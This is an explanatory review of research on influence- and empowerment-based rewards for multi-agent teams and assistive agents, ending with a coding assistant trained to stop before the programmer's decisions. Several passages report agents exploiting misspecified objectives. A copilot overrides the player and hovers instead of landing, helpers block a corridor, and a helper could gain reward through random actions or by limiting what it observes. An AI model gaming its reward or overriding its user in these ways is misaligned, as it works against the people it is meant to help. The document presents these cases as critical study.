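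Park and colleagues added a running total of past influence on each part of the state, which fades slowly, and multiplied new influence by this total whenever it exceeds 1. With their fading rate of 0.99 per step, the rewards in the example become:

| Step | Both push the same box | Each pushes a different box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6.09 | 3.05 |

Agents now gain by working together and staying with one box. A second addition gives more weight to parts of the state whose changes vary little, as measured by entropy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a part whose entropy is 0.23 lower gets about ten times the weight. In Push-2-Box, this gives the boxes more weight than the agents' own positions.

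Of the methods Park and colleagues tested, only their full method solved Push-2-Box. Versions with only one of the two additions failed, as did LAIES, an earlier method that already targeted the boxes. The full method also had the highest success rates in StarCraft and simulated football when agents received a reward only at the end of a game. But Park and colleagues tuned their method for these games and ran the earlier methods with their original authors' settings, which may account for part of the advantage.

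The entropy filter contains no information about the task. It works when the things that are hard to change also matter, such as a goalkeeper's position or an enemy's health. In StarCraft, the weight on the agents' own health rose during training because they were avoiding combat and their health seldom changed. The method then rewarded them for changing it, even though in combat this often means taking damage. Park and colleagues see this as useful encouragement to fight, and it may be, but it depends on the game's own reward to limit it.

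### Influence on opponents

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, November 2026) proposed LEICA, a method for teams whose opponents may change strategy from one game to the next. The team doesn't control the opponents' strategy, but its actions can affect what the opponents do under that strategy. For example, an agent's movement changes its own position immediately, and the enemy may change course in response.

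LEICA begins by separating the parts of the state that the team's current actions change directly from those that they don't. It uses a learned model to predict the next state, then changes one agent's action and checks which predictions change. In a StarCraft-like game, the first group should include the team's positions and the enemy's health, and the second the enemy's positions and the team's health.

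The program gives each directly controlled part two scores. An influence score measures how much the predicted behaviour of the opponents would change if that part were slightly different. A value score measures how sensitive the team's expected reward is to that part. The weight w for each part comes from a mixture of the two, which starts with influence alone and shifts towards value. An agent then earns

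Σ over directly controlled parts of w × (predicted change − average predicted change under the agent's own policy).

An agent that moves one cell 80% of the time changes its position by 0.8 cells on average. Its reward is 0.2 times the weight on position when it moves and −0.8 times the weight when it stands still. These rewards average zero in any one situation, so an agent can't build up reward just by staying where all its actions have large effects. As in Park and colleagues' method, only the size of a change counts.

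Kim and colleagues tested LEICA in five StarCraft-like scenarios, with eight training runs for each and opponents that followed fixed scripts. The standard algorithm, MAPPO, won 61.0% of games against strategies from training and 34.5% against new ones. With an added network for recognising the opponent's strategy, MAPPO won 64.4% and 40.1%. LEICA won 78.2% and 59.5%. The new strategies sometimes differed from one used in training in only one respect, so this is a fairly mild test of generalisation. When random actions replaced 40% of the team's own, LEICA lost its advantage over MAPPO.

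### How much of the gain comes from influence

Researchers often remove one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes, which they call an ablation. For MAGIC, the results were:

| Version | Predator–prey score | "Corridor" map, wins (%) | Five against six, wins (%) | Mixed army, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm alone | 34.1 | 54.8 | 90.5 | 81.4 |
| One step ahead, with gate | 41.8 | 73.1 | 92.4 | 82.1 |
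| Three steps ahead, no gate | 47.3 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 57.6 | 83.4 | 95.6 | 87.3 |

In the predator–prey task, ungated influence accounts for 13.2 of the 23.5 points gained, and the gate adds the other 10.3. Ungated influence also produces most of the gain on the Corridor map. On the other two maps, the gate adds more than ungated influence does, although all these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

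The comparison between one step and three steps is the best evidence that influence on teammates' decisions matters. Teammates take the same first action in every branch and can react only from the second step on, so the one-step version measures only direct physical effects, such as blocking someone's path. Looking three steps ahead instead of one added 15.8 points in the predator–prey task, though some of this may come from physical effects that take longer to appear.

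Yu and colleagues did not test the gate without an influence score. The gate alone would give agents more reward when the team does better than expected, which might explain part of the improvement. Two of their other experiments suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. When they added enough noise to the predictions to make the influence scores almost meaningless, the gated method won 82.4% of the five-against-six battles, fewer than the standard algorithm's 90.5%. Looking ten steps ahead also made the scores meaningless, because prediction errors built up, and the average win rate over the three maps fell to 68.2%, compared with 75.6% for the standard algorithm. These tests can't settle the matter, because a random reward distracts agents in a way that a constant one would not.

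The gate seems to limit the damage from bad estimates. In a predator–prey game with strong random disturbances, the ungated method scored 14.2, the gated one 22.8 and the standard algorithm 21.4. It is less clear whether the gate works by picking out useful influence. Yu and colleagues also tried a separate gate for each agent, based on whether that agent's own action had helped the team. This should identify useful influence better, but it performed no better than the shared gate.

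LEICA's ablations compare different ways of choosing the weights. They use a version in which the researchers divided the state by hand.

| Version | Wins against familiar strategies (%) | Wins against new strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO alone | 53.7 | 19.7 |
| LEICA without its extra reward | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| Weights from value only | 65.7 | 37.1 |
| Weights from influence only | 67.6 | 40.2 |
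| Equal mixture throughout | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| Influence first, then value | 76.0 | 56.5 |

Influence and value did about equally well on their own, given standard errors of 3 to 6 points, and combining them worked much better than either. Even the value-only version rewards agents for their effects on the world, so the table compares ways of choosing which effects to reward, rather than comparing influence with no influence. When the agent's average effect was not subtracted, the win rates fell to 29.2% and 17.0%, below those of MAPPO alone. Rewarding change for its own sake was therefore harmful, although the uncorrected reward may also have been large enough to outweigh the game's own reward.

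Kim and colleagues start with influence because estimates of value are unreliable early in training, but their schedule makes this hard to verify. The share of influence in the mixture falls to half after about 7% of training and to 37% after 10%. The default version gives no extra reward during the first 10% of training, while the program works out how to divide the state. Influence therefore never has the larger share in that version, which still performed about as well as the version in the table.

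## Assistants that empower a person without inferring the person's goal

An assistant needs a reward for increasing what someone else can do, rather than for changing what they do. Guckelsberger and colleagues' companion had such an objective, but it calculated empowerment from the known rules of a game. Later assistants use reinforcement learning to learn how their actions affect a person's control.

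Designers of these assistants want to avoid guessing what the person is trying to do, because an assistant that guesses wrongly can get in the way. One that keeps the person's options open may help with many goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that the goal is door B. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C, because door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C.

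Goal inference usually starts from a list of candidate goals, each with a probability. When the person acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that someone pursuing that goal would take that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if there are two equally likely goals, and a step to the left has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, the step raises the first goal's probability to 0.8. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* that most such systems fix the list in advance. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the assistant can become confident of a goal the person doesn't have.

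### A reward with two parts

AvE is short for "assistance via empowerment". The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c × E_person,

where E_person is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment and c is its weight. R_original covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions.

Du and colleagues wanted the assistant to learn while a person was using it, but existing methods of calculating empowerment were too slow, so they used a proxy that takes less computation. The program simulates several random sequences of actions from the current state and computes the variance of the final states, which measures how widely they spread.

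A larger spread doesn't always mean more empowerment. Suppose there is no noise and random actions take a person equally often to each of five spots one metre apart in a row. The person has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of empowerment, and the variance is 2. A person who can reach only two spots ten metres apart, equally often, has 1 bit of empowerment but a variance of 25. Random gusts of wind would raise the variance without giving the person more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is weak and similar everywhere. On a simulated pendulum, the proxy was highest at the upright position, as true empowerment is.

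### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always headed straight for a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. To estimate empowerment, it sampled 1,000 possible sequences of events, counted the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count.

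The table gives results from 100 trials per condition. The average number of steps covers only the trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Assistant | Success, person in corner | Steps | Success, person in centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
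| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was the best method when the list of possible goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and both stayed stuck until the 1,000-step limit. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block, because that would free a cell. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

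A real person would probably not wait in silence for hundreds of steps, so the simulated person's behaviour may make goal inference look worse than it is. Empowerment also took nearly twice as many steps as correct goal inference when the person started in the centre.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program passed on the player's input unless it rated another action better by more than a set margin. The program had data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags.

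Du and colleagues compared two copilots. Both received a reward for landing at the right place, and one also received an empowerment bonus of 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated flights. The landing reward depended on the flags, so it gave both copilots some information about the goal. They acknowledge that such a copilot will implicitly try to infer the goal from the player's inputs. The study therefore tests whether the bonus improves a copilot that is already learning to help with a particular task.

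The bonus also doesn't distinguish the player's control from the copilot's. Both steer the same craft, and the simulated flights show where the craft could go, regardless of who is steering.

The researchers first paired the copilots with programs that imitated bad pilots. One pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the plain copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Another pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time. It landed in 11.9% of games when flying alone, 38.4% with the plain copilot and 37.3% with the empowerment copilot.

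Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with the pilot that repeated its actions, and it continued to learn as the person played. People could improve with practice, so the researchers varied which copilot they played with first. Players landed in 17% of games with the plain copilot (standard deviation 9) and 33% with the empowerment copilot (standard deviation 7), a highly significant difference.

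Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 on a seven-point scale, against 5.55 for the other copilot). They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. The study did not have people play the same number of games alone, so it shows that the bonus improved the copilot, but not how much either copilot helped.

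### Hovering craft and tunnels

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A craft can reach far more places while hovering than it can from the ground, so the bonus helps a player descend but works against the landing itself. A weight of 0.001 avoided this problem, but the researchers found it by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and checking how often simulated pilots landed, which requires knowing that the goal is to land.

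Du and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for any goal that a person must lose empowerment to reach, such as one inside a tunnel. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. Control over outcomes differs from the ability to reach one's goals, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises empowerment for leaving out both goal attainment and the limits of human rationality.

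### Rewarding the choices left to another agent

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn purely by watching another agent, the leader. Computing empowerment would require the helper to know the leader's possible actions and to simulate their results. The researchers instead proposed three measures of the leader's choice in a state:

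- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so likely states count more than remote possibilities.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

They justify these measures with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Under certain symmetry conditions, most possible reward functions make it optimal to move towards the larger set of future states. More choice should therefore help most leaders, although it can hurt some.

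Entropic choice is H(S′), the first term of the mutual information H(S′) − H(S′|A). If the action A determines the state S′, the second term is zero, and entropic choice equals the mutual information under the leader's actual policy. Otherwise, entropic choice is larger by H(S′|A), so it includes noise that the leader doesn't control.

A helper could exploit this by acting randomly. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy that remains once the helper's own actions are known. This solves the problem, but the measure then excludes any control that the leader exerts through the helper. For example, if a helper faithfully passes on a person's switch setting to a lamp, the helper's actions fully determine the lamp's state, so the remaining entropy is zero.

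Immediate choice is the easiest measure to compute and the furthest from empowerment. It assumes each action leads to a different state, and it depends on how undecided the leader is. The leader in these tests picks better actions more often. If two actions are equally good and it picks each half the time, its immediate choice is 1 bit. If the helper makes one of them so much better that the leader picks it 90% of the time, immediate choice falls to 0.47 bits and the helper loses reward, even though it made the decision easier.

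### Doors, dead ends and pursuers

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid tests, the leader first learned to fetch an apple while the helper moved at random. The researchers then froze the leader's policy and trained the helper. In one test, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers held the door open if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards.

In the other test, the apple lay at the end of a corridor, and the leader could reach it without help. Helpers with a long horizon stayed out of the way. Those with a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few options inside. This tunnel problem occurred even though the leader always wanted the apple and the helper had been able to watch the leader.

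Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the AvE program in both tests, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free only with horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both. They suspect its estimate mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

Larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader came from a pair that had learned to do this together. A new helper, rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice, learned to perform about as well as one rewarded for the apples. The reward worked because a leader stuck waiting beside an apple has only one sensible action, and a cooperative partner soon frees it to move on. The leader's average immediate choice was 19% of the maximum with a random partner and 55% with a cooperative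 one.

In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for a leader's immediate choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. This was probably because the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, whereas immediate choice gave feedback at every step. In both games, the researchers computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's network, so the results don't show that a helper could have estimated that reward by watching the leader, which was the original aim.

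In another test, which involved no movement, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers with different preferences. Consumers failed to get what they wanted in about 34% of attempts when the helper distributed resources at random, and in 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice. A helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences did no better than the one that maximised choice.

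### Estimating effective empowerment from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds back the term that entropic choice omits. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates the mutual information between a person's action and a later state without simulating the world. A successor representation summarizes which states are likely to follow the current one.

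ESR first records people and the assistant acting together. For each step, it stores the state s, the assistant's action r, the person's action a and one later state g. It picks g at random, with later states less likely, as if it moved forward through the recording and stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, g is ten steps ahead on average.

Three neural networks then turn these records into lists of numbers. The first list, φ(s,r,a), summarises the situation including the person's action, the second, φ′(s,r), leaves that action out, and the third, ψ(g), summarises the later state. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a matching score, such as φ · ψ.

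Contrastive training teaches the networks to recognise which later state belongs to which situation. Given N situations and their N later states, the training raises

e^(φᵢ · ψᵢ) / Σ over j of e^(φᵢ · ψⱼ),

the probability the scores assign to the true match for situation i. It does the same in the other direction, from later states to situations, and repeats the process with φ′. To do well, the networks have to learn how much more likely a later state is in this situation than in general. After ideal training,

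φ(s,r,a) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g|s,r,a) / P(g) ] + constant,

φ′(s,r) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g|s,r) / P(g) ] + constant.

Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(g), which leaves the assistant's reward:

log [ P(g|s,r,a) / P(g|s,r) ] + constant.

The average of the log ratio is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. The log ratio in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* also averages to a mutual information. If the assistant blocks a doorway so that the person's action doesn't affect the later state, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

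Finally, the assistant uses reinforcement learning to maximize this reward over time. This produces new recordings, and the process repeats. A version that maximized only the immediate reward did far worse in the gridworld. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks' inputs also hurt performance, especially with many obstacles.

The log ratio can make prediction look like control, as the record of Belikov's card-copying robot can. When someone glances towards the kitchen before walking there, the glance doesn't change where they will go, but the estimate includes it as control over the arrival unless the recorded state includes their goal.

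### A theorem about reward

The paper also asks when effective empowerment helps a person get what they want. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward to expect after a. With β = 0 the person acts at random, and a large β makes the best action almost certain. For γ close enough to 1, the theorem states that

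√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is effective empowerment and J is the person's expected reward, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Rearranged, J is at least (e/β)√E. With β = 10 and E = 1, the person can expect a reward of at least 0.27.

The theorem also assumes "skill coverage" and "ergodicity". Skill coverage means that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so no state is better than another on average. If people want some states more often than others, the argument needs a correction term. Ergodicity means that some pair of policies gives every state a positive probability of occurring after the start.

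The proof uses the person's goal to connect information about the future to reward. In the proof, the effects of any one action have faded by the very distant future, so today's action is informative about that future only because it reveals the goal the person will keep pursuing. The action therefore can't give more information about the distant future than about the goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal much about the goal only if the person has a lot to gain by choosing well.

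This argument doesn't cover irreversible events. If an action can lead into a trap, its effects never fade, even if every state was reachable at the start. Crashes and injuries are irreversible in this sense, and they are among the things people most want an assistant to prevent.

There also seems to be a gap in the last step. A lemma shows that when action values lie between 0 and 1, the information about the goal is at most (β/e)². The proof then multiplies this bound by the square of the person's expected reward, which makes it smaller, but the lemma does not justify the smaller bound. Suppose a person chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. With β = 1, the person picks the good one 73% of the time. The choice then carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal, which exceeds the smaller bound of (0.73/e)² ≈ 0.072. The theorem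 may still be true, but this step would need a different argument.

Even if the theorem holds, it only sets a minimum for reward, so reward need not rise with empowerment. An assistant that raises E from 0.25 to 1 doubles the minimum, but the person's actual reward could fall if it was already far above the old minimum.

### Results with simulated people

ESR's first tests used the AvE gridworld with a simulated person and 2, 5, 7 or 10 obstacles. With two obstacles, AvE learned faster, but both methods ended up performing about equally well. With more obstacles, ESR earned clearly higher rewards, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

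The other tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate recorded human players. The assistant could move ingredients and dishes but received no reward for finished meals. The table gives the scores in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is a method that learns the person's reward function from their behaviour and then pursues it.

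| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, a moderate gain. Its lead over the other two methods in the Cramped Room was much larger, but mostly because both did worse there than random movement. The table therefore doesn't show whether empowerment is better than good goal inference.

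In one recorded scene that illustrates the objective, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to the person's pot gave the person's action more effect.

The method requires the assistant to see the person's actions and to learn by trial and error with them. It also assumes that the assistant and the person observe the same things. An assistant that could limit what it observes might raise its reward without helping. The method also serves one person, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that such help can take control away from a bystander.

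### How real people differ

The simulated cook follows the policy of past players and doesn't learn to work with its assistant. Aronson and Short (2024) found in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* that real users do adapt. Their participants could still reach the goal by correcting for the way a system's "assistance" changed the controls. If an assistant is trained with a simulated person whose policy is fixed, its model of how people respond may become inaccurate once real people get used to it.

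*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning in the Cramped Room can also fail when a human partner does something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. The agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down an onion. They had learned to cook for a score, so their failures are not direct evidence about ESR, but they are a reason to doubt that a high score with an imitated player carries over to real players.

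Some experiments have maximised mutual information with people. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained interfaces that translate a user's commands into actions. They point out that influence alone doesn't make an interface easy to use. Scrambling the letters on a keyboard leaves the user's influence unchanged, since each key still types one character. They therefore added a term for how closely commands depend on the situation, on the assumption that confused users give noisier commands:

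I(command; state) + I(command; next state | state) = I(command; state and next state).

Twelve people used a mouse while a program rotated its movements, trying different angles and keeping those that scored well on the measure. In less than half an hour, the program found angles that let people reach targets much more directly than random angles did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which reverses every movement. People can learn to compensate for this reversal, and the measure gives little reason to prefer no rotation.

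Reddy and colleagues also examined data from an earlier lander study whose assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the players' commands. Players with more influence over the next state tended to score worse. When the researchers instead measured influence over the state at the end of the game, players with more influence tended to score better, because a player whose craft survives can still affect where it lands. They concluded that the designer needs to know whether the user wants control over the next moment or the final result, even though the objective needs no list of goals.

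People sometimes seem to seek empowerment for themselves. According to *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Brändle and colleagues found that players exploring the game Little Alchemy preferred actions that gave them more possible actions later. But Little Alchemy is a game about discovering combinations, and someone with a deadline may have less use for extra options.

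Meanwhile, goal inference has become better at handling many goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Real players needed fewer building actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It could infer the goal from so many possibilities because it had trained on other houses, which have a lot in common. Fu and colleagues used a language model to keep proposing new goals as a person steered a robot arm. If the person's movements fitted none of them, the robot handed back full control. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier methods.

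Neither study compared its assistant with one that maximises empowerment, so they don't show which approach is better. But they weaken the argument that assistants should avoid inferring goals because there are too many to list. The case for empowerment is stronger where people haven't yet decided what they want, or where a wrong guess about their goal causes them a lot of work. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* turned to coding, a task of this kind, and tested its assistant with 18 programmers.

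## A coding assistant trained to leave the decisions to the programmer

Code-completion tools suggest continuations of what a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts or ignores each one. A long suggestion can save a lot of typing, but it relies on a guess about what the programmer wants, and a wrong guess takes time to read and delete. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the obvious part and then stop. They call the method Empower.

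The idea comes from effective empowerment, which depends on what a person actually tends to do. Much of any program is boilerplate, routine code that almost anyone would write at that point. Seeing it typed is little help in predicting how the program will turn out, so a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant type it.

### Where the assistant learns to stop

The assistant is a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a training example, Ellis and colleagues take a finished program, cut it at a random point and look at how it continued. A language model scores this continuation, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch whose total improbability stays below a threshold η:

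i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(t₁, …, tᵢ | x) < η.

Here x is the code before the cut and t₁, …, tᵢ are the next i tokens. The condition requires these i tokens together to have a probability above 2^(−η). The method needs only finished text, with no ratings and no record of which suggestions people accepted.

For example, suppose a programmer has written

```
total = 0
for price in
```

and continues with `prices:` and then, on a new line, `total += price * 0.9`, which takes 10% off each price. The probabilities below are invented.

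| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| `total` | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| `+=` | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| `price` | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| `*` | 0.10 | 0.081 | 3.62 |
| `0.9` | 0.20 | 0.016 | 5.94 |

The simulated tests used η = 0.32, which requires a probability above 0.80, so the training stretch ends after `price` and the programmer decides whether to change the price before adding it. The study with real people used η = 4, which lowers the threshold to 1/16. At this setting the assistant completes much more than the obvious code, because the stretch includes the multiplication sign even though nine in ten programmers would have written something else there.

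The rule doesn't always end a stretch at a decision. Small uncertainties add up, so if every token has a probability of 0.98, a threshold of 0.32 ends the stretch after ten tokens, whether or not there is anything to decide. The rule can also continue a stretch past a decision. If 85% of programmers make the same choice, that choice adds 0.23 bits to the total and the alternative adds 2.74. A stretch that begins there continues only if the programmer made the usual choice, so the assistant may learn to make that choice on the programmer's behalf.

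The scoring model was the assistant before training, and its input was only the code so far, without the problem that the code was meant to solve. If the input had included the problem, the model could have predicted much of the solution, and the rule would have treated the solution as boilerplate. A better scoring model also predicts more of the code, so the assistant writes more of the program at the same threshold.

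### How the rule relates to empowerment

Let A be the programmer's next token and S′ the later text. The effective empowerment of writing that token is

I(A; S′ | x) = H(A | x) − H(A | S′, x) ≤ H(A | x),

because the entropy being subtracted can't be negative. If the next token is nearly certain, H(A | x) is close to zero and so is the empowerment. Ellis and colleagues estimate H(A | x) by −log₂ p for the token that the programmer actually wrote. The average of this number over many programmers is the entropy, provided that the model's probabilities match theirs. A single value can be far from the average, and the researchers themselves call the approximation rough.

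The bound justifies only part of the rule. It implies that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but unpredictable text can have low effective empowerment too. For example, when a programmer picks one of ten equally likely names for a variable, the choice has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of entropy but doesn't affect what the program does.

Whether the name counts as influence depends on the definition of S′. If S′ is the later text and nobody deletes anything, S′ contains the token, so H(A | S′, x) is zero and the empowerment equals the entropy. The variable name contributes its full 3.32 bits, much as Belikov's robot gained control by filling a notebook with random symbols. If S′ were the output of the finished program, the name would contribute zero bits. In practice, the rule therefore uses the entropy of a person's next action, which Franzmeyer and colleagues called immediate choice.

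Empowerment in its original sense would be no use here. A programmer can type any character at any moment, so the channel capacity is as high in the middle of boilerplate as at an important decision, and only the programmer's habits distinguish the two.

Some evidence suggests that entropy picks out decisions in code. *EARL* (2025) examined code for designing computer chips and found that a model's least certain tokens were mostly ones that control timing or conditions, while routine syntax had low entropy. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts mistakes in its programs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, uncertainty about the code scored 0.716, but uncertainty about the comments scored 0.375. A comment can be worded in many ways, and an assistant that stops at each comment leaves the programmer with choices that hardly matter.

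The derivation also doesn't show that having the assistant write the dull parts gives programmers more influence later, since that depends on what they do with the time they save.

### Tests with a simulated programmer

A language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the programs used to train the assistant. It made one attempt at each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and Ellis and colleagues kept every attempt, correct or not. Gemma then played the programmer in tests on 554 other contest problems. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, and Gemma accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. A problem could take up to 50 rounds.

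The researchers tried three models as assistants. They compared the models trained with Empower to the same models before training and to versions fine-tuned to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of a program, whatever those were. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

| Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
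|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

The original abstract from October 2025 reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the average gain in the table of detailed results is 109% over the 10-token version and 117% over the 20-token version. These are still large improvements that roughly double the success rate. In a second set of tests, with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the largest single gain over a fine-tuned baseline was about 191%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the 192% figure.

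The second set of tests also showed that acceptance is a poor guide to usefulness. The simulated programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained Llama assistant with a 10-token limit and solved 15.6% of problems. With Empower, it accepted only 32% of suggestions but solved 28.2% of problems. The researchers therefore added a score that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write. Empower came first on this score with all three assistant models and both simulated programmers, although with Qwen3-8B its lead in the second set was within the margin of error.

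These tests favour Empower because the same model wrote the training programs and played the programmer, so the assistant had practised predicting the programmer it would help. The second set has the same problem, because the researchers retrained the assistants on programs by Llama-3.3-70B, which also played the programmer there. But the fine-tuned baselines had the same advantage, so it can't explain Empower's lead over them.

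The simulated programmer also couldn't change code once it was in the program, so every bad suggestion it accepted was permanent, which favors a cautious assistant. It was told to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, and not to reject one for being short. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show how the assistants compare but not how much any of them helped or whether the weaker ones did harm.

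Simulated users often differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. For Empower, the most striking difference is that Gemma, as the simulated programmer, accepted 67% of suggestions from the Llama version of the assistant, while real programmers accepted 8%, although the threshold was not the same.

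### Eighteen programmers

In the study with people, each participant worked on a small Python program to simulate either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

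Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer them.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
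| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 participants. If people had no preference, the probability of 14 or more choosing Empower would be 0.015, which is the reported p-value. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 52% to 94%, so the study is good evidence that most such programmers would prefer Empower, but little evidence of how large the majority is. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24).

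Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but it made 38% fewer suggestions, so participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant. The other assistant's suggestions were also nearly twice as long, so it probably contributed more text to the programs. Participants still preferred Empower, which fits the researchers' view that an assistant can annoy people by completing too much.

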